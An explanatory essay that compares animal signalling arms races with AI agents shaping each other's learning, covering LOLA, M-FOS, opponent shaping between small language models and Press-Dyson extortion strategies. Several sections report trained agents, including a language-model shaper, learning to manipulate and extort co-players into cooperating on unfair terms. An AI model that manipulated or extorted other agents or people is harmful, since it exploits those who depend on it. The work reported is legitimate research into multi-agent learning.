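# Animal arms races of manipulation and mind-reading as a model for AI agents that shape each other's learning

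## The animal arms race and what a comparison with it must show

Animals influence one another with signals, which are calls, postures, scents, colours and movements that evolved because of their effect on whoever perceives them. Some biologists describe this evolution as an arms race. Signallers evolve to manipulate receivers, receivers evolve to predict signallers and resist them, and each change on one side changes which traits benefit the other. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, applied the idea beyond signals to predators and prey, to cuckoos and the birds that raise their chicks, and to ant queens and workers whose interests in the brood differ. They added that arms races need not account for most of evolution.

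AI agents can have a similar relationship. An AI agent is a program that observes and acts, and the agents discussed here also adjust their behaviour to raise a score. When two such agents share an environment, each learns partly from what the other does, so one can choose its actions to influence how the other learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Such agents might escalate without limit, the one that adapts faster might exploit the other, or both might settle into dealings they can rely on. Biologists have argued for each of these outcomes in animals, but their arguments apply to AI agents only to the extent that the causes are the same.

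*Manipulation* here means acting so that another agent behaves or learns in a way that benefits the actor, whether or not the other agent benefits too. *Mind-reading* means predicting another agent's behaviour from available cues. Neither term implies conscious intent, and an animal can mind-read without attributing thoughts to anyone.

### From information to manipulation

Until the 1970s, most researchers in animal behaviour thought animals signalled to pass on information. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen defined communication as an exchange in which one animal signals and another responds, to the benefit of the species. On this view, movements that happened to reveal what an animal was about to do evolved to be larger and more stereotyped because clearer signals helped everyone.

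That picture assumed that natural selection works for the good of the group, an idea most biologists gave up in the years after 1966. An animal that holds back for the sake of its group leaves fewer offspring than a neighbour that does not, so restraint becomes rarer. Honest signalling between rivals is then hard to explain. Two dung flies waiting each other out for a dunghill could save time if each announced how long it would stay and the less patient one left at once. But a fly that exaggerated would beat every honest fly. Selection would then favour flies that ignored announcements, and the signalling would collapse.

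In a 1978 chapter called *Animal signals: information or manipulation?*, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs defined communication by the sender's advantage alone. An actor does something that selection has shaped to affect a reactor's senses, and the reactor's behaviour changes in the actor's favour. The reactor may gain or lose. A male frog croaks from one spot and females come to him, so he doesn't have to travel to find them. An anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like a worm, and small fish swim up to its mouth. Dawkins and Krebs thought these signals were more like advertising than conversation.

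Critics replied that the reactors in this account were too passive. The birdsong researcher Michael Beecher still considers this its serious weakness. His *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (2021) points out that selection should produce "sales resistance" where responding lowers a reactor's fitness. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, had already revised the theory to give reactors an active role as mind-readers. Animals benefit from anticipating what others will do, so selection sharpens their use of any telltale cue. For example, if a dog bares its teeth before it bites, an opponent that flees at the sight of teeth avoids injury. But once opponents flee from bared teeth, a dog that is unable or unwilling to fight can drive them off by baring its own. The reactor's skill has given the signaller what Krebs and Dawkins call "a key with which he can unlock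 the other's nervous system".

The revision also set limits on the race. Where signaller and receiver want the same thing, as when a honeybee directs its sisters to nectar, receivers are eager to respond, and signals should come to take as little effort as they can while remaining detectable. Krebs and Dawkins called these "conspiratorial whispers". Loud, elaborate signals that take more effort should be found where interests conflict.

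### The cycle in a fish

Splitfins, which are small live-bearing fish, show how the steps follow from one another. Female splitfins eat damselfly larvae, so reacting to things that look like a larva helps them find food. That reaction gives males a means of control. Males now signal with a yellow tail band that mimics a larva and triggers feeding responses in females, according to the 2024 paper *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*. Biologists call such a signal a sensory trap because it exploits a response that evolved for another purpose.

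Females caught in the trap get less food because the bands distract them from real prey. Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012), in *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, studied live-bearing fish whose females have evolved resistance, and traced that resistance to the lost food. Resistant females have a higher response threshold, meaning that they need a stronger stimulus before they react. In theory, a higher threshold should favour males with more conspicuous bands, which can start the cycle again. But if females come to distinguish the band from a larva, it can serve as a reliable mating signal that no longer reduces how much they eat.

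An animal that flees from bared teeth is predicting the dog in front of it, but the female splitfin is in effect predicting a larva, and the male profits from her mistake. Krebs and Dawkins allowed for such cases, holding that mind-reading commonly prepares the way for manipulation but that manipulation can evolve without it. Any dependable response an animal has can be used to control it, even one that has nothing to do with the manipulator.

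### Where the race leads

Beecher thinks the arms race between signallers and receivers usually leads to signals that receivers can rely on. Receivers can ignore bad signals, and they can also refuse to respond until signallers provide something useful, even when providing it harms the signallers. A male túngara frog attracts more females if he adds a "chuck" to his call, though chucks also attract frog-eating bats. Male toads judge a rival's size by the pitch of its croak, which a small toad cannot easily lower. Beecher calls this process "reciprocal manipulation", in which each side is selected to control the other and the long-run compromise is mostly reliable signals. He finds the same idea in a later paper from Krebs and Dawkins's side of the debate, which allowed that a race between manipulation and receivers' "sales resistance" might end in honest signalling.

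Penn and Számadó (2021), in a commentary of the same title, disputed even "mostly reliable". They answered that no theory gives grounds for expecting signals to be honest on average, and that theoretical models can contain a great deal of deception. They also rejected the best-known explanation of honesty, the handicap principle, which holds that receivers can trust a signal because it is wasteful to produce. In their view, honesty depends on what a cheat would lose by cheating, and an honest signaller may lose nothing. The threat displays of birds may work this way. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, describes models in which a weak animal that bluffs fares worse than one that signals honestly because of how opponents react to the bluff, although the display itself does the signaller no harm.

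Hurd also shows that the word "honest" is ambiguous. In some bird flocks about half of all alarm calls are false, and the caller snatches food while the others take cover. Each false call looks like deception, but a bird that knows a predator is present for only half of the calls may still benefit on average from taking cover. A race that ends in "honest signalling" may therefore end only in signals that are worth heeding on average.

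The predicted link between conflict and costly signals is on weaker ground. Krebs and Dawkins offered no formal model of it, and Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, built one. A signaller knows whether a hidden state is high or low, for instance whether it has found food. It can send a signal at cost C<sub>S</sub>. The receiver knows only whether a signal came, and can respond at cost C<sub>R</sub>. If the state is high, a response brings P<sub>S</sub> to the signaller and P<sub>R</sub> to the receiver; if the state is low, it brings neither of them anything. Setting one of the two payoffs below zero creates a conflict of interest. Honest signalling with a trusting response is stable only if

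P<sub>S</sub> > C<sub>S</sub> > 0 and P<sub>R</sub> > C<sub>R</sub> > 0,

that is, only if both parties come out ahead after costs.

Noble then let populations of 100 strategies evolve for 500 generations, with 25 runs for each of 121 payoff combinations. No communication took hold where interests conflicted. In a version with continuously variable signal costs, brief, unstable bouts of communication appeared near the border of the cooperative region, but the escalation that Krebs and Dawkins described never began, because receivers stopped responding. Inside the cooperative region, signal costs were highest where the receiver barely gained from responding, and fell as its gain grew. Noble concluded that both "expensive hype" and conspiratorial whispers should exist, but in a much smaller range of cases than the original theory implied.

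Manipulation did evolve once Noble gave receivers a reason to keep responding or made them slow to stop. In one variant, receivers earned a bonus for a low response threshold, as if they also used the same senses to find food. In another, their thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate. In both variants, signallers got responses that did not benefit the receiver within the signalling game, and only then did the signals that most reduced the signaller's fitness appear. The splitfins fit the bonus variant well, since a female would go hungry if she stopped responding to larvae.

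Field observations further complicate the link between conflict and the resources a signal needs. Hurd notes that poisonous animals advertise themselves with vivid colours although they and their predators have little conflict of interest, while conventional signals that need few resources seem most common in fights, where conflict looks sharpest. The conflict in fights may be less sharp than it looks, because although each fighter wants the other to give way, both would rather avoid injury.

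### Behaviour that never settles

All of this assumes that evolution reaches a resting point. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, doubted that it often does. Their "Game of Presence" has an actor, which is either present or absent, and a reactor, which decides how much effort *x* to invest. For example, the reactor could be a female bird deciding how much to put into breeding when a male is on the territory. When the actor is present, its payoff is *x* and the reactor's is *x* − *x*². The reactor does best at *x* = 0.5, while the actor always gains from a higher *x*.

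If actors can have only one appearance, evolution settles at 0.5. Enquist and colleagues then allowed actors to change their appearance by mutation and gave reactors a separate, evolvable response to each appearance. Evolution no longer settled over 15,000 generations. New appearances kept spreading and replacing old ones, reactors typically gave more than was good for them, and the excess grew with the number of appearances available. Selection cannot correct a response to an appearance that no actor currently uses, so such responses drift at random, and some drift upward. A mutant actor whose appearance draws one of these higher responses prospers until reactors adjust, and by then responses to other unused appearances have drifted upward.

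The researchers repeated the simulation with a small artificial neural network as the reactor. The network's ability to generalise from familiar appearances to unfamiliar ones reduced the manipulation but did not end it. When they stopped the reactors from evolving, the actors became better manipulators, and when they stopped the actors instead, the reactors reached their optimum. Enquist and colleagues rely heavily on a 1996 experiment in which William Rice did the equivalent of stopping the reactors, by letting male fruit flies evolve while preventing females from doing so. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at mating with already mated females and at securing paternity, and females exposed to them died at a higher rate.

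Receivers escape manipulation in Noble's model but not in the Game of Presence, the model of Enquist and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the receivers' situations differ. Noble's receivers can opt out at no loss, and the signals they face differ only in strength. The reactors in the Game of Presence gain from responding to some degree and face an open-ended supply of new appearances. Lasting manipulation seems to need both a receiver with a continuing reason to respond and a signaller able to invent new signals. Enquist and colleagues add that players must decide after observing one another and that their interests must conflict at least in part.

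The theory of animal arms races is fairly sound, but it doesn't yield a general law of escalation. Anglerfish and cuckoos show beyond dispute that one species can manipulate another. Manipulation within a species is harder to establish, because researchers can seldom measure how much response would be best for the receiver. Enquist and colleagues conceded in 2002 that nobody had rigorously tested whether conflict makes displays costlier. Dawkins and Krebs had already listed several possible outcomes of a race, including extinction of one side, a mutual optimum, and endless cycling. Anyone who uses "the arms race" to predict the behaviour of AI agents has to say which of these outcomes they mean and what causes it.

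### A common game and two ways of adapting

Researchers studying animal behavior and those studying AI agents both rely on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Two players repeatedly choose, at the same time, to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. Defecting earns a higher score in any single round whatever the other player does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Repetition matters because a player can base its next move on what the other has done so far.

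In biology the scores stand for *fitness*, an organism's expected reproductive success. Strategies that score well leave more copies of themselves, and no individual needs to understand the game. The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. Write E(*a*, *b*) for the payoff to a player of strategy *a* against strategy *b*. Then *s* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *m*,

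E(*s*, *s*) > E(*m*, *s*), or E(*s*, *s*) = E(*m*, *s*) and E(*s*, *m*) > E(*m*, *m*).

An alternative must do worse against the common strategy, or else do equally well against it and worse against its own kind.

The strategy "tit for tat" narrowly fails the definition. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose that matches last ten rounds on average and that neither player knows which round is the last. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each. A player that always defects gets 5 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and 1 in each later round, about 14 in all, and so cannot invade. But a player that always cooperates scores 30 against both tit for tat and its own kind. While everybody cooperates, nobody retaliates, so selection does not maintain retaliation. Unconditional cooperators can then multiply by chance, and defectors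 can exploit them for 5 points a round. The Game of Presence has a similar weakness.

For an AI agent, the score is *reward*, a number that its designer chooses and that training pushes the agent to raise. The agent's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and much of this training changes them through repeated *gradient steps*. In each step, the training procedure estimates how a slight change in each weight would affect expected reward, then moves every weight a little in the direction that raises expected reward.

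One round of the prisoner's dilemma is enough to see the effect. Let an agent cooperate with probability *p* and its co-player with probability *q*. The agent's expected reward is

V = 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*,

and the slope of V with respect to *p* is −(1 + *q*). The slope is negative for every value of *q*, so each gradient step makes the agent less cooperative. An agent that learns like this is a *naive learner*: it improves its own reward while treating the co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners in the one-round game drive each other down to mutual defection and score 1 apiece, although the term 4*q* makes each agent's reward depend more on its co-player's choice than on its own. A naive learner ignores that term because it cannot change *q* within the step. An agent that could influence how *q* changes over later steps would have every reason to try, and that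 is the opening for opponent shaping.

### When a conclusion carries over

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), set out an analogy as two columns, for example sound in one and light in the other. Each row pairs similar properties, such as echo with reflection, loudness with brightness, and pitch with colour. Causal relations connect the properties within each column. Hesse held that similarities alone do not justify an inference from one column to the other, and that the causal relations must also correspond. Physicists once reasoned that because sound travels through air, light must travel through a medium too, which they called the ether. Sound needs air because a sound wave consists of air in motion. Light does not consist of a medium in motion, so the inference failed even though the rows matched.

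In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Paul Bartha holds that anyone arguing by analogy must state the relation that yields the conclusion in the familiar case, then check that no known difference breaks that relation in the new one. By this test, a conclusion about animal arms races transfers to AI agents only if the causal relation that supports it in animals is also present among the agents.

Animal receivers remain open to novel signals because selection does not correct responses to signals that are never used. An AI agent has the same gap in its responses to any pattern of play it never met in training. There are many such patterns, since even ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with two moves per player, can unfold in more than a million ways. To that extent, the conclusion carries over to AI agents. But a designer can deliberately create strange co-players and train an agent against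 them before it ever meets one, which a population of fish cannot do for itself. How much this difference weakens the conclusion depends on how much of the gap such training closes.

The pairings below could be examined in the same way. Each is only a resemblance until someone shows that the cause at work in the left-hand case also operates in the right-hand one.

| In the animal race | Proposed counterpart among AI agents |
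|---|---|
| Signaller | Agent that chooses moves for their effect on a co-player |
| Receiver | Co-player that acts on, or learns from, those moves |
| Cue, such as bared teeth | Past moves, messages or readable code |
| Mind-reading | Prediction of a co-player's next move or next learning step |
| Manipulation by signals | Opponent shaping |
| Sales resistance, such as a higher response threshold | Learning that takes the co-player's influence into account |
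| Natural selection over generations | Gradient steps on weights, or in-context learning (adapting within one episode with the weights unchanged) |
| Fitness | Reward chosen by a designer |
| Genes shared among relatives | Weights or code shared among copies |
| Evolutionarily stable strategy | Strategies that further training leaves unchanged |

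## How one AI agent shapes another, and why adapting makes an agent exploitable

An agent that knows how a naive learner's reward works can predict the learner's next step, and can change that step if its own behaviour affects the reward. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) built a learning rule called LOLA on this fact. Researchers have since found stronger methods, but LOLA's equations remain the simplest way to see how shaping works.

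### Steering the co-player's next step

Suppose agent 1 controls a single number *x* and agent 2 a single number *y*. Real agents have far more weights, but the rule has the same form. Write V<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) and V<sub>2</sub>(*x*, *y*) for their expected rewards. If agent 2 is a naive learner, its next step is

Δ*y* = η ∂V<sub>2</sub>/∂*y*,

where ∂V<sub>2</sub>/∂*y* is the rate at which agent 2's reward rises with *y*, and η sets the size of the step.

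A naive agent 1 would climb V<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) as though *y* stood still. A LOLA agent climbs V<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), its reward once agent 2 has taken that step. For a small step,

V<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*) ≈ V<sub>1</sub>(*x*, *y*) + Δ*y* · ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂*y*.

Because Δ*y* itself depends on *x*, differentiating with respect to *x* gives the LOLA agent a direction with an extra term:

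∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂*x* + η (∂²V<sub>2</sub>/∂*x*∂*y*)(∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂*y*).

A naive learner would follow only ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂*x*. The rest is the *shaping term*. Its mixed derivative, ∂²V<sub>2</sub>/∂*x*∂*y*, measures how much a rise in *x* steepens the slope agent 2 is climbing, and ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂*y* measures how much agent 1 gains when *y* rises. If both are positive, agent 1 has a reason to raise *x* even at some immediate loss, because agent 2 will respond by raising *y*. The full derivative also contains Δ*y* · ∂²V<sub>1</sub>/∂*x*∂*y*, which Foerster and colleagues left out to focus on steering the co-player's step.

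A small example shows the rule at work. Let

V<sub>1</sub> = 2*y* − *x*²/2 and V<sub>2</sub> = *xy* − *y*²/2.

Agent 1 benefits from a high *y* and bears the cost of any *x* other than zero. Agent 2 does best when *y* equals *x*. (The term that LOLA omits is zero here.)

If both agents are naive learners, agent 1's slope is −*x*, so it moves *x* to 0, agent 2 follows until *y* = 0, and both rewards are 0. If agent 1 instead uses LOLA with η = 0.5, its direction is −*x* + 0.5 × 1 × 2, or 1 − *x*, because ∂V<sub>1</sub>/∂*y* = 2 and the mixed derivative is 1. Agent 1 stops at *x* = 1 and agent 2 settles at *y* = 1, so agent 1 gets 1.5 and agent 2 gets 0.5. An agent 1 that foresaw agent 2's complete response would know that *y* ends up equal to *x*. Its reward would then be 2*x* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = 2, and both agents would get 2.

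Agent 1 shapes agent 2 purely for its own benefit here, and agent 2 gains only by luck. The shaping term depends on the slope of agent 2's reward with respect to *y*, not on the reward's level, so the same method can also harm a co-player. Suppose we subtract *x*² from V<sub>2</sub>. Agent 2 cannot reduce that loss by changing *y*, so the slope is the same and both agents behave as before. But agent 2 now ends with −0.5 against the LOLA agent and −2 against the agent with full foresight, compared with 0 against a naive agent.

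Shaping doesn't automatically produce cooperation either. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, a co-player's slope is −(1 + *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of cooperating. The more the agent cooperates, the more the co-player gains by defecting. The mixed derivative is −1 and the shaping term is −η(4 − *p*), so a LOLA agent gives up cooperating even faster than a naive learner. Repeating the game changes this, because an agent can then make cooperation worthwhile for its co-player by cooperating more often after the co-player has cooperated.

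Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated game with different payoffs. Mutual cooperation gave each player −1, mutual defection gave each −2, and a lone defector got 0 while its partner got −3. Each policy was five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, close to the −2 of permanent mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit for tat.

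When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Naive learners averaged −1.99 against each other, so both sides gained from the shaping, as in the worked example, though the LOLA agent gained more.

These agents had access to each other's exact policies. Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA agents in the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent has a colour, and it loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of that colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's weights, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate the other's policy from its play.

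LOLA's deeper problem is that it treats every co-player as naive, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) had already traced the failures to agents that press ahead because they expect the other to give way, and found that restoring the term LOLA omits was key to a stable method.

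This can lead to large losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 at the other's expense, but if both go straight, each loses 100. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA agents learn to go straight. They averaged 0.94 against naive learners but −85.96 against each other.

### Learning to shape over many updates

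LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. In the worked example, each of agent 2's learning steps closes half the gap between *y* and *x*. An agent chooses *x* = 1 if it looks one step ahead, 1.5 if it looks two steps ahead, and 1.75 if it looks three. Only an agent that foresees the whole response chooses 2. Calculating derivatives through many learning steps soon becomes impractical, and it requires knowing the co-player's learning rule.

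Lu and colleagues avoided both difficulties with M-FOS, a method in which an agent finds out by trial and error how its co-player learns. The agents play an episode of the ordinary game, the co-player updates its policy, and the M-FOS agent chooses a policy for the next episode. After 100 of the co-player's updates, training adjusts the M-FOS agent to raise its total reward over the whole sequence. An early episode that earns little can therefore be worthwhile if it leaves the co-player easier to exploit later. In the simpler games, the M-FOS agent could see the policy each side had just used, but it never had access to the co-player's learning rule.

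M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against a naive learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while the naive learner averaged −2.14. A player that always defects can never average less than −2, so the learner would have done better to defect every round than to learn. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating often, then alternated between a policy that gave the learner some reason to cooperate and one that simply defected. The learner adjusts in small steps, so it was always still adjusting to a policy that M-FOS had already dropped.

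M-FOS also beat LOLA, which had seemed fairly hard to exploit. Foerster and colleagues had pitted LOLA against a "second-order" version that anticipates a LOLA co-player, and this version did slightly worse than a second LOLA agent would have. They suggested that LOLA might be stable among rules that follow local gradients, but warned that a wider search could find ways to exploit it. Lu and colleagues ran such a search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best of many candidate agents, and found an M-FOS agent that averaged −0.73 while LOLA averaged −2.09. When they trained M-FOS with a standard gradient method instead, the two sides roughly tied, at −1.03 and −1.02, so an agent that resists one search method may still be exploitable by another.

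Two M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with each other, averaging −1.01, and mostly settled on something like tit for tat. Agents that learn independently from random starting points are unstable in such games, so Lu and colleagues started each agent's training against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplified M-FOS so that a single network both plays the game and shapes its opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) then adapted the approach to language models. The players were two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024, and each answered every round with one token, such as C or D. Each scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 4 and its partner 0.

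Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner's weights changed after every episode, and its prompt contained the rules and the previous round's moves. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of the outcomes, which carried over from one episode to the next. The shaper's weights changed only at the end of the trial, to raise its reward over all five episodes. It could therefore learn how its play in one episode affected the co-player in later ones.

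In the baseline, two naive learners ended in mutual defection and scored 1.00 each per round. After training, a shaper paired with a naive learner averaged 3.96, and the learner averaged 0.10. The shaper defected almost all the time while its co-player almost always cooperated, although the co-player could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly towards zero. Shapers did nearly as well against co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

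Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper's fuller prompt could explain its advantage. They gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes within the current episode, and both still scored 1.00. The evidence that language models can shape one another is therefore good for this setting, but the setting is narrow, with one small model, two permitted moves and no conversation. The researchers also adjusted the shaper's training settings from game to game.

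The same method produced very different results when the shaper had different incentives. When Garcia Segura and colleagues doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation to 6 and left the co-player's payoffs unchanged, the pair cooperated, with the shaper averaging 5.88 and the co-player 2.86. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but hunting hares is safer, a shaper raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96.

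Shaping can also help larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a simulated economy where companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The method makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit the others when it has been doing well, and less likely when it has been doing badly. Agents trained this way produced more total wealth than agents trained with a standard method. However, Duque and colleagues had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation to create a real conflict between private and common interests.

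### Extortion

M-FOS had to learn how to exploit its co-player, but in some games a fixed rule is enough. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can enforce a fixed relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. An example uses the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a player that chooses its next move as follows:

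| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Its score above 1, minus three times the co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column treats a cooperative move as 1 and a defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the extortioner goes from 1 to 11/13, a fall of 4/26. Over a long match these rises and falls must average out to zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling for ever. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the entry beside it, so the last column must average out to zero too. If *s*<sub>X</sub> is the extortioner's average score and *s*<sub>Y</sub> the co-player's, it follows that

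*s*<sub>X</sub> − 1 = 3(*s*<sub>Y</sub> − 1).

Mutual defection would give each player 1, and the extortioner takes three quarters of everything the pair gains above that. The co-player's choices affect the total gain but not the fraction the extortioner takes.

If the co-player cooperates in every round, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the co-player 21/11, or about 1.91. This is unfair, but 1.91 is the most the co-player can get. Whenever the co-player raises its own score, it raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Press and Dyson concluded that the best response for a player that simply adapts is to give in. The extortioner doesn't need to predict anything or even track how its co-player is learning, because the co-player's pursuit of its own reward leads it to cooperate.

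When two extortioners of this kind meet, each demands a surplus three times the other's. Both demands can be met only if both surpluses are zero, so they score 1 each. They stay at that score because neither cooperates again once both have defected.

Extortion is also much better at beating opponents than at earning a high score. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) describes a tournament among 204 strategies. An extortioner that demanded four times its opponent's surplus outscored its opponent in 86% of matches, but it averaged only 1.82 points a turn and came 201st. Tit for tat never outscored an opponent, but it averaged 2.64 and came 69th. The most successful strategies, which their designers had trained to maximise total score, extorted weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones.

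Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, reached a similar conclusion. They generated 1,000 random pairs of fixed opponents and looked for the best strategy against each pair, given full knowledge of how both opponents play. The best strategy was often not extortionate, since fixed opponents cannot learn to give in.

### Does good prediction expose an agent?

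Krebs and Dawkins held that an animal's skill at mind-reading gives others a way to control it. Lu and colleagues came close to testing this idea directly in AI agents. They paired M-FOS with an agent that saw M-FOS's policy for the next episode in advance and played the best reply to it. No co-player could have predicted the episode better, yet M-FOS discovered how to extort this one without being told to look for extortion. M-FOS averaged −0.71, which is higher than the score for mutual cooperation, and the two players' scores fell close to the straight line that marks Press and Dyson's extortion.

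Accurate prediction limited the agent's losses but didn't stop M-FOS from exploiting it. A player that sees the next policy and replies as well as possible can always fall back on defection, so M-FOS could not push it below −2. The naive learner, which lagged behind M-FOS's changes, did fall below −2. Both agents were exploitable for a reason that has little to do with accuracy. Each reliably moved towards whatever reply scored best at the time, so M-FOS could choose a policy for the reply it would produce. Neither took into account that its own replies would influence what M-FOS did next. As Lu and colleagues point out, an agent that took this into account could in principle punish extortion until it was no longer worthwhile.

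The claim about animals therefore also holds for AI agents, with the same qualification as for the splitfins: an agent is exploitable because it responds dependably. Good prediction makes it more exploitable when it makes that response quicker or more reliable. An agent that never adapts can't be shaped, but it also gets none of the benefits of adapting.

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance which agent would be the shaper. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) investigated whether ordinary training could make the same agent both a shaper and a target. Their agents were small neural networks that received the full history of each game as input. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and its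 partner got −1.

Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed players, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent wasn't told which kind of co-player it faced and had to infer this from the moves. Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and others with a method they devised. Their method trains a network to predict moves and rewards, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds, and then favours the moves that turn out well in the simulation. Agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

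To find out why, Weis and colleagues recreated the process in stages. They first trained an agent against fixed players only. It learned to recognise each opponent's habits during a game and shift towards the best reply without changing its weights. This in-context learning did the same job as a naive learner's weight updates, but much faster.

Next they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. With the prediction-based method, the extortioner earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. With A2C it earned about 1.25, apparently by using a more irregular strategy tailored to its victim.

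Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Within a game, each agent pressured the other into cooperating more. Training then strengthened that tendency in the weights, and over many games both agents moved towards full cooperation.

This looks like the opposite of what happens between two of Press and Dyson's extortioners, which end up defecting forever. The outcomes differ because Press and Dyson's players follow fixed rules. An extortioner makes cooperation the more rewarding reply, and two extortioners that can still learn will both act on that incentive. As they become more cooperative, the unfair terms they were trying to impose disappear.

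Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game who they were facing, including the exact probabilities any fixed player used to choose its moves. In the other, they removed the fixed players, so that agents trained only against each other. In both cases the agents ended in mutual defection. The agents in the first experiment had no need to learn about their opponents during the game, and those in the second never met the varied opponents that would have given them a reason to acquire that ability. Without in-context learning, the agents could not be extorted, so nothing drew them away from defection. In this setting, the same in-context learning that made agents exploitable also allowed them to learn to cooperate.

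The evidence isn't equally strong for both training methods. In the final stage, where two extortioners met, the A2C agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some runs later fell back into defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Removing the fixed players is also a less clean test for the prediction-based agents, because it meant changing their initial training data.

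### People who refuse to give in

Press and Dyson assume that the co-player tries only to maximize its own score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested their argument on people. They had 60 students each play 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without telling them whether their partner was a person or a machine. Half the students faced an extortionate program. The stronger version of this program enforced the same factor of three as the strategy in the table, but with larger swings from round to round. The other half faced a generous program, which encouraged cooperation just as strongly but bore the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff.

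The extortionate programs outscored the students they played against, as the theory predicts. But they earned only about 0.19 to 0.21 euros a round, while the generous programs earned about 0.24. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program.

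Refusing to cooperate cost students money. Against the stronger extortioner, each drop of ten percentage points in a student's cooperation went with a loss of 1.1 cents a round for the student and 2.9 cents for the program. The extortioner's own rule accounts for most of this difference. A player that fixes its gains at three times its co-player's also fixes its losses at that ratio, so the co-player can hurt it at relatively little cost. More than half of the students reported that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

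Unlike the receivers in Noble's model of animal signalling, the students stopped cooperating even though cooperation would have earned them more, so their resistance depended on caring about something besides the score. It also could not change the extortioners' behaviour, because these programs had fixed strategies. Against an extortioner that does learn, holding out could bring later gains that make up for the early losses, and *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) proposes "unbending" strategies to bring about fairness and cooperation. The extortioner's incentives also matter. In another experiment, *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), extortion withstood punishment when players earned a bonus for being more competitive.

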